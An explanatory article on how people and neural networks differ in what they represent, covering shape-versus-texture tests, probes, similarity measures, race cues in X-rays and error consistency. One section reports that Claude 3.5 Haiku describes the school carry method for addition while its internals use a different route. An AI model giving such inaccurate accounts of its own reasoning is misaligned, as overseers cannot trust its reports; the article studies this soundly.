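# How humans and AI systems represent the same inputs differently, and why learned representations are hard to verify

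## What it means for a person and a model to represent an input differently

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "elephant". Most classifiers today are artificial neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants a computer has tuned on a large collection of labelled pictures. On ordinary photographs, a good classifier mostly gives the labels a person would give. But a person and a network may use different properties of a picture to reach the same label, and they can then disagree about a picture in which those properties no longer occur together.

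Researchers use "representation" to mean the pattern of internal activity that an input produces in a network or a brain. Two systems can represent an input "differently" in several senses, and evidence of a difference in one sense is easy to mistake for evidence of a difference in another.

### From a picture to an activation vector

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers in total. The first layer of a network computes many weighted sums of these numbers, adds a constant to each sum, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative values into zero. In symbols, h = σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of numbers, W holds the weights, b holds the added constants, and σ is the nonlinear function. The next layer does the same to h, and so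 on through the network.

A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it computes for one input, and each number is the output of one "neuron". ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, reduces a picture to 512 numbers before assigning it to one of 1,000 categories (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*). The final layer computes a score for each category as a weighted sum of those 512 numbers, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. We can also picture the activation vector as a point in a space with 512 axes, which lets us talk about distances between pictures and directions in the space. Language models work in much the same way, except that the numbers at the start represent pieces of text.

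During training, a computer runs the network on labelled pictures and calculates the loss, a number that is low when the scores favour the correct labels. It then changes every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. People choose the data, the architecture and the loss, so they specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Nothing in the procedure states which properties of a cat the network should use, and any pattern that predicts the label will help to lower the loss. A classifier treats a tail or a pair of ears no differently from any other equally predictive pattern, including patterns that a person would find meaningless, according to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

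### Two senses of "feature"

The usual word for such a property is "feature", and the literature uses it in two senses.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function that takes an input and returns a number, f: X → ℝ. Their example is a function that measures how furry an image is. If the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature is useful when it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) over the data is above zero. A function of the pixels can be a feature under this definition even if no network has ever computed it.

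That breadth is also a weakness. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) object in *Toy Models of Superposition* that "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not, though all three are functions of the input. They consider limiting the term to properties that people understand, but hesitate because a network that predicts protein structure might detect a chemical regularity that nobody yet understands. They tentatively define features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and admit that this definition is slightly circular.

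The other sense places the feature inside the network, as a direction in activation space. On this view a layer's activation vector is approximately a sum,

h(x) ≈ a₁(x)v₁ + a₂(x)v₂ + a₃(x)v₃ + …

where each v is a fixed vector and each a(x) is a number that depends on the input. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses the same formula and has a name for each part: a(x) is the feature activation, which measures how strongly the pattern is present in the input, and v is the feature vector. The formula therefore contains both senses at once. To keep them apart, a feature is the function, and a feature direction is the direction along which a network is thought to encode it.

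The two can come apart in several ways:

- A network may encode a feature without giving it a direction of its own. The angle of an edge is a plausible case: if the activations for different angles lie around a circle, no single straight line through the space tracks the angle. Barez and colleagues list a number of published counterexamples to the idea that all features are directions, and treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.
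- A direction may have more to do with what the network is about to produce than with what it has received. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the analogy of a nervous system, where some activity means "reach arm" and describes nothing in the scene.
- The direction can change while the function stays put. Multiply a layer's activations by some invertible matrix, undo the multiplication in the next layer's weights, and the result is the same model with every feature direction moved, a point Elhage and colleagues make about word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words).
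- A network may encode more features than a layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Feature directions then overlap, and a reading along one of them picks up traces of others.

### Two classifiers with the same score

Suppose a training set contains photographs of cats and elephants. Every cat in it has a cat's outline and fur, and every elephant has an elephant's outline and bare skin. Let the feature "outline" be +1 for a cat's outline and −1 for an elephant's, let "fur" be +1 for fur and −1 for bare skin, and let the label y be +1 for cat and −1 for elephant. On every training photograph, outline = fur = y.

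A classifier that uses only outline and one that uses only fur both label every training picture correctly. So does any mixture of the two, because the score w·outline + (1 − w)·fur equals the label y (+1 or −1) on every training picture, for any w between 0 and 1. The simple loss that Ilyas and colleagues use as an illustration, the average of −y times the score, is therefore −1 for every w. Since the training data don't favor any mixture, the one that training arrives at depends on other things, such as the starting weights or how easily a given architecture can compute each feature from pixels. Testing on new photographs from the same source doesn't distinguish the mixtures either, because outline and fur go together there too.

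| Picture | Outline | Fur | Label from the outline classifier | Label from the fur classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cat | +1 | +1 | cat | cat |
| Ordinary elephant | −1 | −1 | elephant | elephant |
| Cat's outline filled with elephant skin | +1 | −1 | cat | elephant |

The score for the hybrid in the last row is w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1, so a mixture returns "cat" when w is above one half and "elephant" when it is below. Cue-conflict experiments show pictures of this kind to both models and people. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls a decision rule a shortcut if it works on test data resembling the training data but fails on different data, and contrasts it with the solution the designers intended. Which of the two rules is the shortcut therefore depends on the program's purpose. If the program were meant to sort pelts, the outline rule would be the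 shortcut.

Matching behaviour on ordinary inputs therefore does not show what a network has learned. A strength of behavioural testing is that a well-chosen unusual input can distinguish between two candidates without anyone looking inside the network. But someone must first think of the property to test, such as fur. In real photographs, many properties accompany the label, including backgrounds, lighting and fine pixel patterns, and no one has a complete list.

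Even if a person and a model agreed on every possible input, they could still represent those inputs differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) discusses a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so that its outputs together form a picture of a skull. The output is correct at every coordinate. One symmetric rule could produce both halves of the skull, but conventional training usually produces two pathways inside the network that are uncorrelated yet entangled. This makes no difference to someone who only wants the picture, but it matters to anyone who plans to change the network's weights or describe how it works.

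### Encoded and used

Inspecting a network's hidden layers can also mislead, because a network can encode information that it does not use. Suppose the last hidden layer of the outline classifier holds just two numbers, the outline value and the fur value, and the final weights on them are 1 and 0. Anyone who inspects that layer can tell whether the animal has fur, but the label depends only on the outline value.

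Researchers usually look for encoded information with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict some property from a model's activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes a typical case from language processing. The researcher freezes a network trained to classify how two sentences relate, collects its activations for many sentences, and trains a probe to predict the tense of the main verb from them. If the probe does well, researchers usually conclude that the network encodes tense, but this does not show that the network uses tense to classify the sentences. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) explains that a model cannot use a property that can't be extracted from its representations, but it may well not use one that can be. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the same distinction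 in neuroscience, where a variable that researchers can decode from brain activity may play no part in producing the behaviour.

A definition of "encoded" must also limit how powerful the probe can be. The pixels contain all the information in a picture, so a sufficiently powerful probe could detect fur from the earliest layer of almost any network, and its success would reflect the probe's ability more than the network's representation. Researchers therefore favour simple probes. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) repeats a warning that a complex probe may infer features that the network does not use. However, a simple probe can miss information that the network holds in a more complicated form.

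### Three kinds of difference

A person and a model may rely on different cues, as when one classifier's answer depends on outline and another's on fur.

A person and a model may also differ in which inputs they represent as similar. A model might place a cat nearest to a fur rug, while a person would place it nearest to a lion. To measure similarity in a model, researchers compare the activation vectors of many pictures in pairs, for example by multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The results form a square table called the representational similarity matrix. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) writes this matrix as HᵀH, where each column of H is one activation vector. Researchers can build a comparable table for people by asking them which of two pictures is more like a third.

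A person and a model may ignore different changes to an input. Changing a photograph's pixels by a few brightness levels in a carefully chosen pattern can change a classifier's label without a person seeing any difference. The altered photograph is called an adversarial image. A change that is obvious to a person also sometimes leaves the model's activations almost unchanged.

A difference of one kind does not imply a difference of another, as the two-number layer shows for cues and similarity. Multiplying the outline classifier's fur value by ten changes no labels, because the final weight on fur is zero, so the network still relies on outline. But it does change the distances. The hybrid with a cat's outline and elephant skin was 2 units from both the ordinary cat and the ordinary elephant. It is now 20 units from the cat and 2 from the elephant, and the classifier still labels it "cat".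 In the original network, changing the final weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1) makes the network rely on fur instead of outline, but every activation vector stays the same, and so does every similarity.

Braun and colleagues prove the general version for two-layer networks without the nonlinear function. Such a network computes W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output unchanged but generally changes the similarity matrix. Their equations allow further freedom, which they use to arrange the hidden vectors of a set of items into the shape of an elephant while the network still solves its task perfectly. Practical networks probably have less freedom than this. They also find that a network that must tolerate random noise in its weights needs a similarity structure determined by the task.

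Ignored changes vary separately again. Two classifiers can both go by outline, one from a coarse, blurred version of the picture and the other from edges one pixel wide, and a little speckle will then upset only the fine-edged one. Similarity tables can miss such a difference. In Braun and colleagues' equations the weights on any direction in which the training inputs never vary are free, and these weights drop out of the similarity matrix for those inputs. Two networks can thus agree on every training label and on every similarity between training pictures, and still react differently to a change that no training picture contains. Nor does shared indifference to some changes imply shared cues, since the outline classifier and the fur classifier may both be unaffected by overall brightness. (If two systems ignored exactly the same changes out of all possible ones, they would have to sort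 pictures into the same groups, hybrids included. An experiment can try only a few.)

### What verifying a representation would mean

Verifying a representation means supporting a specific claim about what a system encodes or uses with evidence that others can check. For example, someone who claims that a classifier recognises cats by their outline has to specify the network, the layer and the range of pictures the claim covers. They then need to show that outline can be recovered from the activations, and that the label changes as predicted when they alter only the outline information inside the network. Even a successful alteration shows that a component matters to the output without showing what the component does, a distinction Hu and colleagues describe as one between causal relevance and causal role. The evidence must also rule out fur, which requires pictures that separate it from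 outline, because a direction that tracks outline in ordinary photographs tracks fur equally well. It is harder to show that the classifier does not use fur, since finding one direction that controls a behaviour does not exclude others, as Barez and colleagues caution in the case of a language model's refusals. Comparing the model with people requires showing people the same pictures and specifying whether the comparison concerns the cues they use, the pictures they treat as similar or the changes they ignore.

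## Which cues models and people rely on

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made a picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and about 1,200 others like it, for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Much of the later dispute about which cues networks use is about that experiment. ImageNet is a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, and in 2018 nearly all good image classifiers were CNNs.

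*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reviews evidence against the belief, once held by many researchers, that networks recognise objects by their shape, as people do. The evidence includes an earlier series of experiments in which two CNNs, AlexNet and VGG-19, did poorly on silhouettes, glass figurines and outline figures.

### The cue-conflict test

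Geirhos and colleagues took pictures of objects from 16 everyday categories and pictures of textures from the same categories, such as a close-up of elephant skin. They then combined an object picture with a texture picture using a style-transfer algorithm, which adjusts an image's pixels until a network's activations match the object picture in layout and the texture picture in the statistics of its small patterns. The resulting image has the shape of one category and the texture of another.

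People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then a burst of visual noise, and had to choose one of the 16 categories quickly. The time pressure is there to capture perception and leave little room for reasoning. The networks received the same pictures, and the experimenters converted their scores for ImageNet's 1,000 categories into the same 16. They then set aside every answer that named neither the shape nor the texture, and calculated

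shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers).

| Who answered | Shape answers | Texture answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The gap is very large, but the score excludes answers that match neither shape nor texture. A network that gives 22 shape answers and 78 texture answers to 100 pictures scores the same as one that gives 11 shape answers, 39 texture answers and 50 that match neither. Style transfer also uses a CNN to define texture, so the pictures may contain the kind of surface pattern that CNNs detect best.

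Results from BagNet pointed the same way. This network adds up evidence from small patches of a picture and ignores how the patches fit together, so it cannot use overall shape. According to the 2023 review, it nevertheless resembles standard CNNs such as VGG-16 and ResNet-152 in the features it is sensitive to and the errors it makes. Wieland Brendel, one of its inventors, concluded in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that deep learning had improved on earlier methods, but by less than some people had hoped.

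People don't always rely on shape either. In *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022), 109 participants tried to identify objects from pictures reduced to a single cue. The most helpful cue depended on the kind of object. The 95.9% figure therefore applies to people choosing between two cues in 16 particular categories, and would presumably be lower for animals that differ mainly in their coats, such as leopards and jaguars.

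### Removing a cue instead of contradicting it

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that forcing a choice between two cues confounds the measurement. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour in the pictures and compared how well people and networks performed. On this test, CNNs rely mainly on local shape, the form of small parts of the picture. Modern training methods and newer architectures, such as the vision transformer, substantially reduce that reliance. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other.

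They also found that the cues models use vary by field. Models for ordinary photographs rely most on shape, those for medical images rely on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture.

The two designs can disagree about the same network without either being wrong. Take the earlier classifier that scores a picture as w·outline + (1 − w)·fur, and let w be 0.3. A cat's outline filled with elephant skin scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the network answers "elephant", and a cue-conflict test records a preference for texture. Now remove the fur information by setting it to zero. An ordinary cat scores 0.3, and the network still answers "cat". It would also answer "cat" without the outline, with a score of 0.7. In this simplified case the suppression test finds no loss of accuracy from removing either cue. (In a real network a score of 0.3 leaves less margin for noise than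 0.7, so removing fur would cost more.)

A cue-conflict test shows which of two conflicting cues a system follows, while a suppression test shows how well it does without one of them. The conflict score is therefore little help in judging whether a network *can* recognise shape. In a suppression test, however, smoothing away a picture's texture also tends to soften its edges, and a picture without texture is unlike anything in the training data. Accuracy may therefore fall because the picture is unfamiliar, not because the network needed the missing cue. Testing people on the same pictures helps to separate these explanations, but only partly, since people have seen cartoons and line drawings.

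In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper from the chip company BrainChip, Kayyam (2026) argues that CNNs without feedback connections remain fundamentally biased towards texture because of their design, and that more data will not help. Some of the dispute over texture and shape is about definitions. Researchers can classify a wrinkle in elephant skin as texture or, because it is a short curved edge, as local shape. Kayyam contrasts CNNs with people, who rely on *global* shape, and this contrast is compatible with Burgert and colleagues' finding about *local* shape. It would be more useful to test whether networks can recognise an object from its whole form.

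### Whole outlines and the arrangement of parts

In September 2026 the journal iScience published a large test of this by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, the team manipulated 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks that varied widely in design and training. Some pictures were plain black silhouettes. Others showed a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable contour. A third set filled the frame with rows of many small objects, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline.

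No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions. Whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone, the networks did worse than people. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with many small crosses. People could still name them easily, but most networks failed completely, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, chain mail or nematode worms. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026) reports the conclusion that current vision models do not fully resemble people, even though they learned from huge numbers of photographs taken by people.

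The test with crosses is arguably partly unfair to the networks. Crossword puzzle, chain mail and nematode are all ImageNet categories, and a classifier restricted to those categories cannot answer "a cat made of crosses". If the picture contains both a cat's outline and a grid, "crossword puzzle" is a poor answer but not an absurd one. This objection applies less to the plain silhouettes, which contain no misleading pattern, and the networks also did worse than people on those.

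Silhouettes can also make a network seem more sensitive to overall shape than it is, because it might recognise one from a single distinctive part, such as an ear. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, tested this by altering animal silhouettes to disrupt the arrangement of the parts while preserving the parts. This impaired people's recognition but not the networks', which suggests that the networks relied on the parts. Changes to training and architecture did not make the networks sensitive to the arrangement.

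More recent networks do better on a related test. A visual anagram is a pair of pictures built from the same patches in different arrangements. One arrangement might show a rabbit and the other an elephant. A system that only tallies local patterns cannot get both right. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) scores networks on how often they do. BagNet performs at chance, as expected, but the other networks vary widely, and transformers trained without labels or on pictures with text score highest. The score also predicts other abilities, such as tolerance of noise. These results are good evidence that not all neural networks are insensitive to arrangement.

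People may also use the three-dimensional form of an object in a way that networks do not. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tested this with 120,000 rendered images of objects, shown from many viewpoints with substituted textures, some with shading and internal contours and some without. If someone uses shading to work out an object's volume, shading should help most when the viewpoint is unusual and the outline reveals little about its shape. People show this pattern, but the networks, which included one CNN and two transformers, appear to treat shading as one more surface cue.

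### Mistakes on the same pictures

Experiments on a single cue can only detect differences that someone thought to look for. Comparing errors doesn't require choosing a cue in advance, because a person and a network that use the same information should tend to make mistakes on the same pictures.

Two systems that are both usually right will agree on most pictures by chance, so researchers correct for this with a measure called error consistency:

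error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

A person and a network agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each gets 80% of the pictures right. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they agree on 84%, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures. A stricter measure, misclassification agreement, is how often they choose the same wrong label for pictures that both get wrong.

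Errors are rare on clear photographs, so these tests use distorted ones, but there is no obvious way to match an amount of blur to an amount of noise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use human difficulty as the common scale. They convert each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)), subtract the average for undistorted photographs from the average for a given distortion, and divide by the standard deviation for undistorted photographs. They applied this to an existing data set and sorted its 65 distortion conditions into four groups. In the most extreme group, people were guessing and their errors had little in common, so a network's failure to match those errors is uninformative.

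When images were mildly distorted, people's errors overlapped more with other people's than with those of any kind of network. This was mostly still true with stronger distortions, although the margin narrowed under heavy blurring. Vision-language models, which are trained on pictures together with text, were the most consistently human-like, but Xu and colleagues conclude that no model agrees with people nearly as closely as people agree with each other.

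That conclusion is a little too strong for the paper's results. With mild distortions, several models approached the human level of misclassification agreement, meaning that when a model and a person both got a picture wrong, they chose the same wrong label nearly as often as two people did. The remaining gap is more in which pictures models and people get wrong. The human baseline also rests on only four participants per condition. The ranking of older architectures is unclear because the abstract describes CNNs as closer to people than vision transformers under mild distortion and further from them under strong distortion, while the introduction reports the reverse.

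The iScience study had similar results for models trained on images and text. dpa-AFX reports that their accuracy across the conditions was much more human-like than that of conventional networks, but that they lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or tested it in isolation.

When a model also produces text, its answer depends on how the request is worded. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a range of vision-language models on cue-conflict pictures and found that they often had a stronger shape bias than the image networks inside them. Changing only the prompt moved one model's shape bias from 49% to 72%. None of the models reached the human figure. Newer commercial models may score differently, but the effect of the prompt is a reason to distrust any single figure for such a model, which may have access to both shape and texture and report whichever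 one the prompt seems to favour.

### Race in X-rays

Networks can also use information that radiologists cannot see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from the group in question than to a random patient outside it, so guessing would give 0.5. On X-rays the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

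The researchers then looked for the cues the networks were using. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the pattern of diseases 0.61, so neither explained the networks' performance. No single region of the body explained it either. The networks still did well after the researchers had filtered the images so heavily that a person could hardly recognise them as X-rays.

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) later gave a partial explanation. The networks' predictions depended on technical settings, such as the view of the chest and the processing of the image, and these settings differed between groups of patients in the hospital data. Some of what looked like a hidden sign of race in the body therefore came from how staff had taken the image, though the settings did not fully explain the networks' predictions.

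A network trained to detect disease from chest X-rays might encode a patient's race without using it to make a diagnosis. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined such networks and found that a probe for race cannot show whether they use it. The networks made different errors for different groups, but part of the difference disappeared when the researchers balanced the test patients across groups for characteristics such as age and rates of disease.

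*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared many diagnostic networks and found that those encoding more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The researchers could correct the gaps for one hospital's data, but the correction often failed on data from elsewhere. Lotter also reduced a known tendency to miss disease in some groups by adjusting for the view of the X-ray, without giving the network any information about race. These results make it plausible that diagnostic networks take shortcuts related to race, but they don't show that any particular network does. A radiologist can't determine this by reviewing the images, because the cue is invisible to them.

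### How a language model adds two numbers

People can ask a language model how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, how it completes "36+59=" and compared its explanation with what they could trace inside the model.

They found two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum from the rough size of each number and arrives at about 92. The other uses only the last digits and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

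When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it generated a description of the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The tracing showed no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to do addition separately, because this helped it predict the next piece of text correctly.

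Their account depends on a substitute network that only approximates parts of the original model, and on their own descriptions of what its features respond to, though they checked parts of the account by altering features inside the original model. Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three open models and concluded that these models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by combining rotations. This also differs from the method taught in school.

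A model's description of its method can be fluent and arithmetically correct but wrong about how the model got its answer. I would put less weight on the contrast with people, because plenty of adults would estimate that 36 + 59 is a bit under 100 and then fix the last digit, and might still recite the school method if a teacher asked.

### Whether the difference will last

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still expect better training to remove the gap between networks and people, on the grounds that the networks learned from the wrong pictures or the tests favoured people.

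The preference for texture reported in 2018 is probably not a permanent property of neural networks, or even of CNNs. Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which they had replaced the textures of the photographs with those of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81% with no change in architecture. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, trained on billions of images.

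Training also changes more specific abilities. Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception in models*, found that networks tuned on photographs of faces almost completely failed to recognise faces from their geometry alone, while networks tuned on textureless faces coped readily with textured ones. The first group had not needed to learn geometry to recognise faces in photographs. People effortlessly join aligned fragments of an edge into a longer contour. Doshi (2025) found that standard CNNs do not, but that they can be tuned to do so. Santa Fe Institute's *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes in the same way* (2026) describes models of three-dimensional shape that become more human-like when they build their representation in a hierarchy, which suggests that some of the gap comes from architecture but that designers can change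 it.

The case for a lasting difference is stronger for whole shapes and for patterns of errors. The iScience study covered more than 200 networks with many kinds of training, and all of them fell short on silhouettes. A network with a high shape bias could still have this weakness, because the bias only means that the network favors shape over texture when the two conflict. The shape it relies on could still be a collection of parts.

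With enough training data, networks may close even this gap. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on fragmented drawings of objects from 12 everyday categories. Ferra.ru's *Учёные объяснили, почему человек лучше ИИ распознаёт объекты по фрагментам*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people remained accurate with as little as 35% of the contour, and that the only networks to approach them had learned from enormous image collections and received extra training for the task. Temple University (2025) reports a similar result for preschool children, who recognised objects better than every model except those with more visual experience than a person could have. These results suggest that networks can learn to do what people do, though not in the way people learn it.

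Comparing networks with people is also complicated because different stages of human vision represent images differently. In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner showed people natural images and scrambled versions with the same visual features in a different arrangement. People can easily tell these apart, but activity in the category-selective regions of the visual cortex did not distinguish them, and neither did CNNs trained on ImageNet. The networks may therefore resemble one stage of human vision fairly well but lack whatever processing the rest of the brain applies to that stage's output.

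## How similarity between human and model representations is measured

The parts of a network don't correspond to the parts of a brain, which makes the two hard to compare. A layer of a network may compute 512 numbers for a picture while an experimenter records from 157 sites in a monkey's brain, and nothing pairs the fortieth number with the fortieth site. Studies of people often have no brain recordings, only judgments about which pictures are alike. Researchers have several methods for comparing models with brains or human judgments despite these problems, and a model can do well on one method and badly on another.

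### Comparing tables of dissimilarities

Representational similarity analysis doesn't need the missing pairing, because it compares how similar any two pictures are within each system. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, use a common version. For every pair of pictures, they calculate one minus the correlation between the network's two activation vectors. This dissimilarity is 0 for two pictures that produce the same pattern and 1 for two that produce unrelated patterns. These values form one table, and brain recordings for the same pictures give a second. They then rank the entries in each table and correlate the ranks. They choose the network's best layer on a separate set of pictures and fit nothing else to the brain data.

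Take three pictures: a cat, a tiger and a striped cushion.

| Pair | Dissimilarity for people | Rank | Dissimilarity for the model | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat and tiger | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Cat and cushion | 0.9 | 3 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Tiger and cushion | 0.8 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair. Here the differences are −1, 0 and 1, so the result is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

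People and the model disagree about which two items are most alike, even though a score of 0.5 looks like moderate agreement. People put the tiger nearest the cat and the model puts it nearest the cushion, so the odd one out would be the cushion by people's dissimilarities and the cat by the model's. The score is 0.5 because both rank the cat and the cushion as the least alike. It is also weak evidence of agreement, because three pairs have only six possible orders and half of those score 0.5 or more.

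The type of correlation also affects the result. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the same six numbers is about 0.02, because it depends on how much the model and people differ on the tiger and the cushion, whereas ranking reduces that difference to one place.

Actual studies use many more pictures. A set of 1,854 objects has about 1.7 million pairs, so luck is no longer a serious worry. However, most of those pairs are unrelated objects, such as a hammer and a strawberry. A model that separates animals, tools and food can probably score well while still misplacing the tiger, and the final score doesn't show which pairs it got wrong.

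### Fitting the model to people

The score can also be too low. Suppose the model computes two features, whether something is an animal and whether it has stripes. The cat is (1, 0), the tiger (1, 1) and the cushion (0, 1). If stripes count twice as much as being an animal, the squared distances are 4 for cat and tiger, 5 for cat and cushion, and 1 for tiger and cushion, which matches the model's order in the table. If being an animal counts twice as much as stripes, the same two features give distances of 1, 5 and 4, which matches people's order, and the rank correlation rises to 1. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) makes the point more generally that people and models may share dimensions but weight them differently, in which case a correlation between whole similarity tables understates their agreement.

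A fitted measure weights the model's features so that they predict the human or animal data as well as possible. For neurons, this is usually done by regression. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses regression to compare 162 models with recordings from two macaques that viewed 22,248 pictures of objects. The recordings come from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The researchers reduce each model's features to 50 dimensions, then predict the response at each recording site as a weighted sum of those dimensions. They fit the weights on four fifths of the pictures and test them on the rest. Because a site's response varies each time the animal sees the same picture, even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. The median ceiling on the correlation was 0.71 for one monkey and 0.83 for the other.

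But many different models do well on such tests, as Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) found in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting*. If nearly every model fits, a good fit is poor evidence that a particular model works as the brain does.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how bad this problem is for judgments. They used THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 objects with several million human answers to the question of which of three objects is the odd one out. Their method multiplies a model's activations X by a matrix of weights W and takes the similarity of two pictures to be the product of their reweighted vectors, so the whole similarity table is XWWᵀXᵀ. For three pictures a, b and c, the predicted probability that people call a the odd one out is

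exp(S_bc/T) ÷ [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)],

where S_bc is the similarity of b and c, and T sets how random the answers are. The more alike b and c are, the more likely a is to be the odd one out. If W changes nothing, this tests the model as it stands. If every entry of W is free, a layer of 512 units gives the researcher 262,144 numbers to adjust.

The researchers fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments in this way. Several came close to the highest accuracy that human disagreement allows, and no single model was significantly better than the others. The researchers then used one of the fitted models to generate artificial answers, with as much randomness as people show, and fitted all 20 models again to those answers. A sound method should pick out the model that generated them. They repeated this test 600 times for each amount of data.

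With a few thousand judgments, the method picked the right model less than 20% of the time (guessing would give 5%). With 100,000, a typical size for a small experiment, it was right less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it stayed below 80%. The mistakes were systematic: the method kept picking a version of OpenAI's CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions, when another model was correct. In a larger set of 30 models, the method identified the kind of training behind the answers only 73.7% of the time.

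With the cat, tiger and cushion, a model that relies mostly on stripes and one that relies mostly on whether the picture shows an animal end up with the same distances once each is given the weights that best fit people's answers. Consistent with this, Avitan and Golan found that the right model was hardest to identify when fitting had changed its arrangement of the pictures most. Restricting the fit made the right model easier to identify but made the models worse at predicting people's real answers. Adding data doesn't remove this trade-off. They suggest choosing pictures on which the fitted models disagree, instead of more pictures of the usual kind.

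Their simulations cover only judgments, and they warn that the problem may be more or less severe for neurons. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, a conference abstract, provides some evidence that it occurs there too. It compares a standard ResNet-50 with a variant that better resists adversarial images. Both models predicted neural responses to natural photographs almost equally well. The researchers then used each model to synthesise pictures that should raise or lower a site's activity by set amounts, and one model's pictures did this dramatically better than the other's. Accurate predictions for photographs therefore did not guarantee accurate predictions for pictures designed to test the model.

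### Predicting the model from the brain

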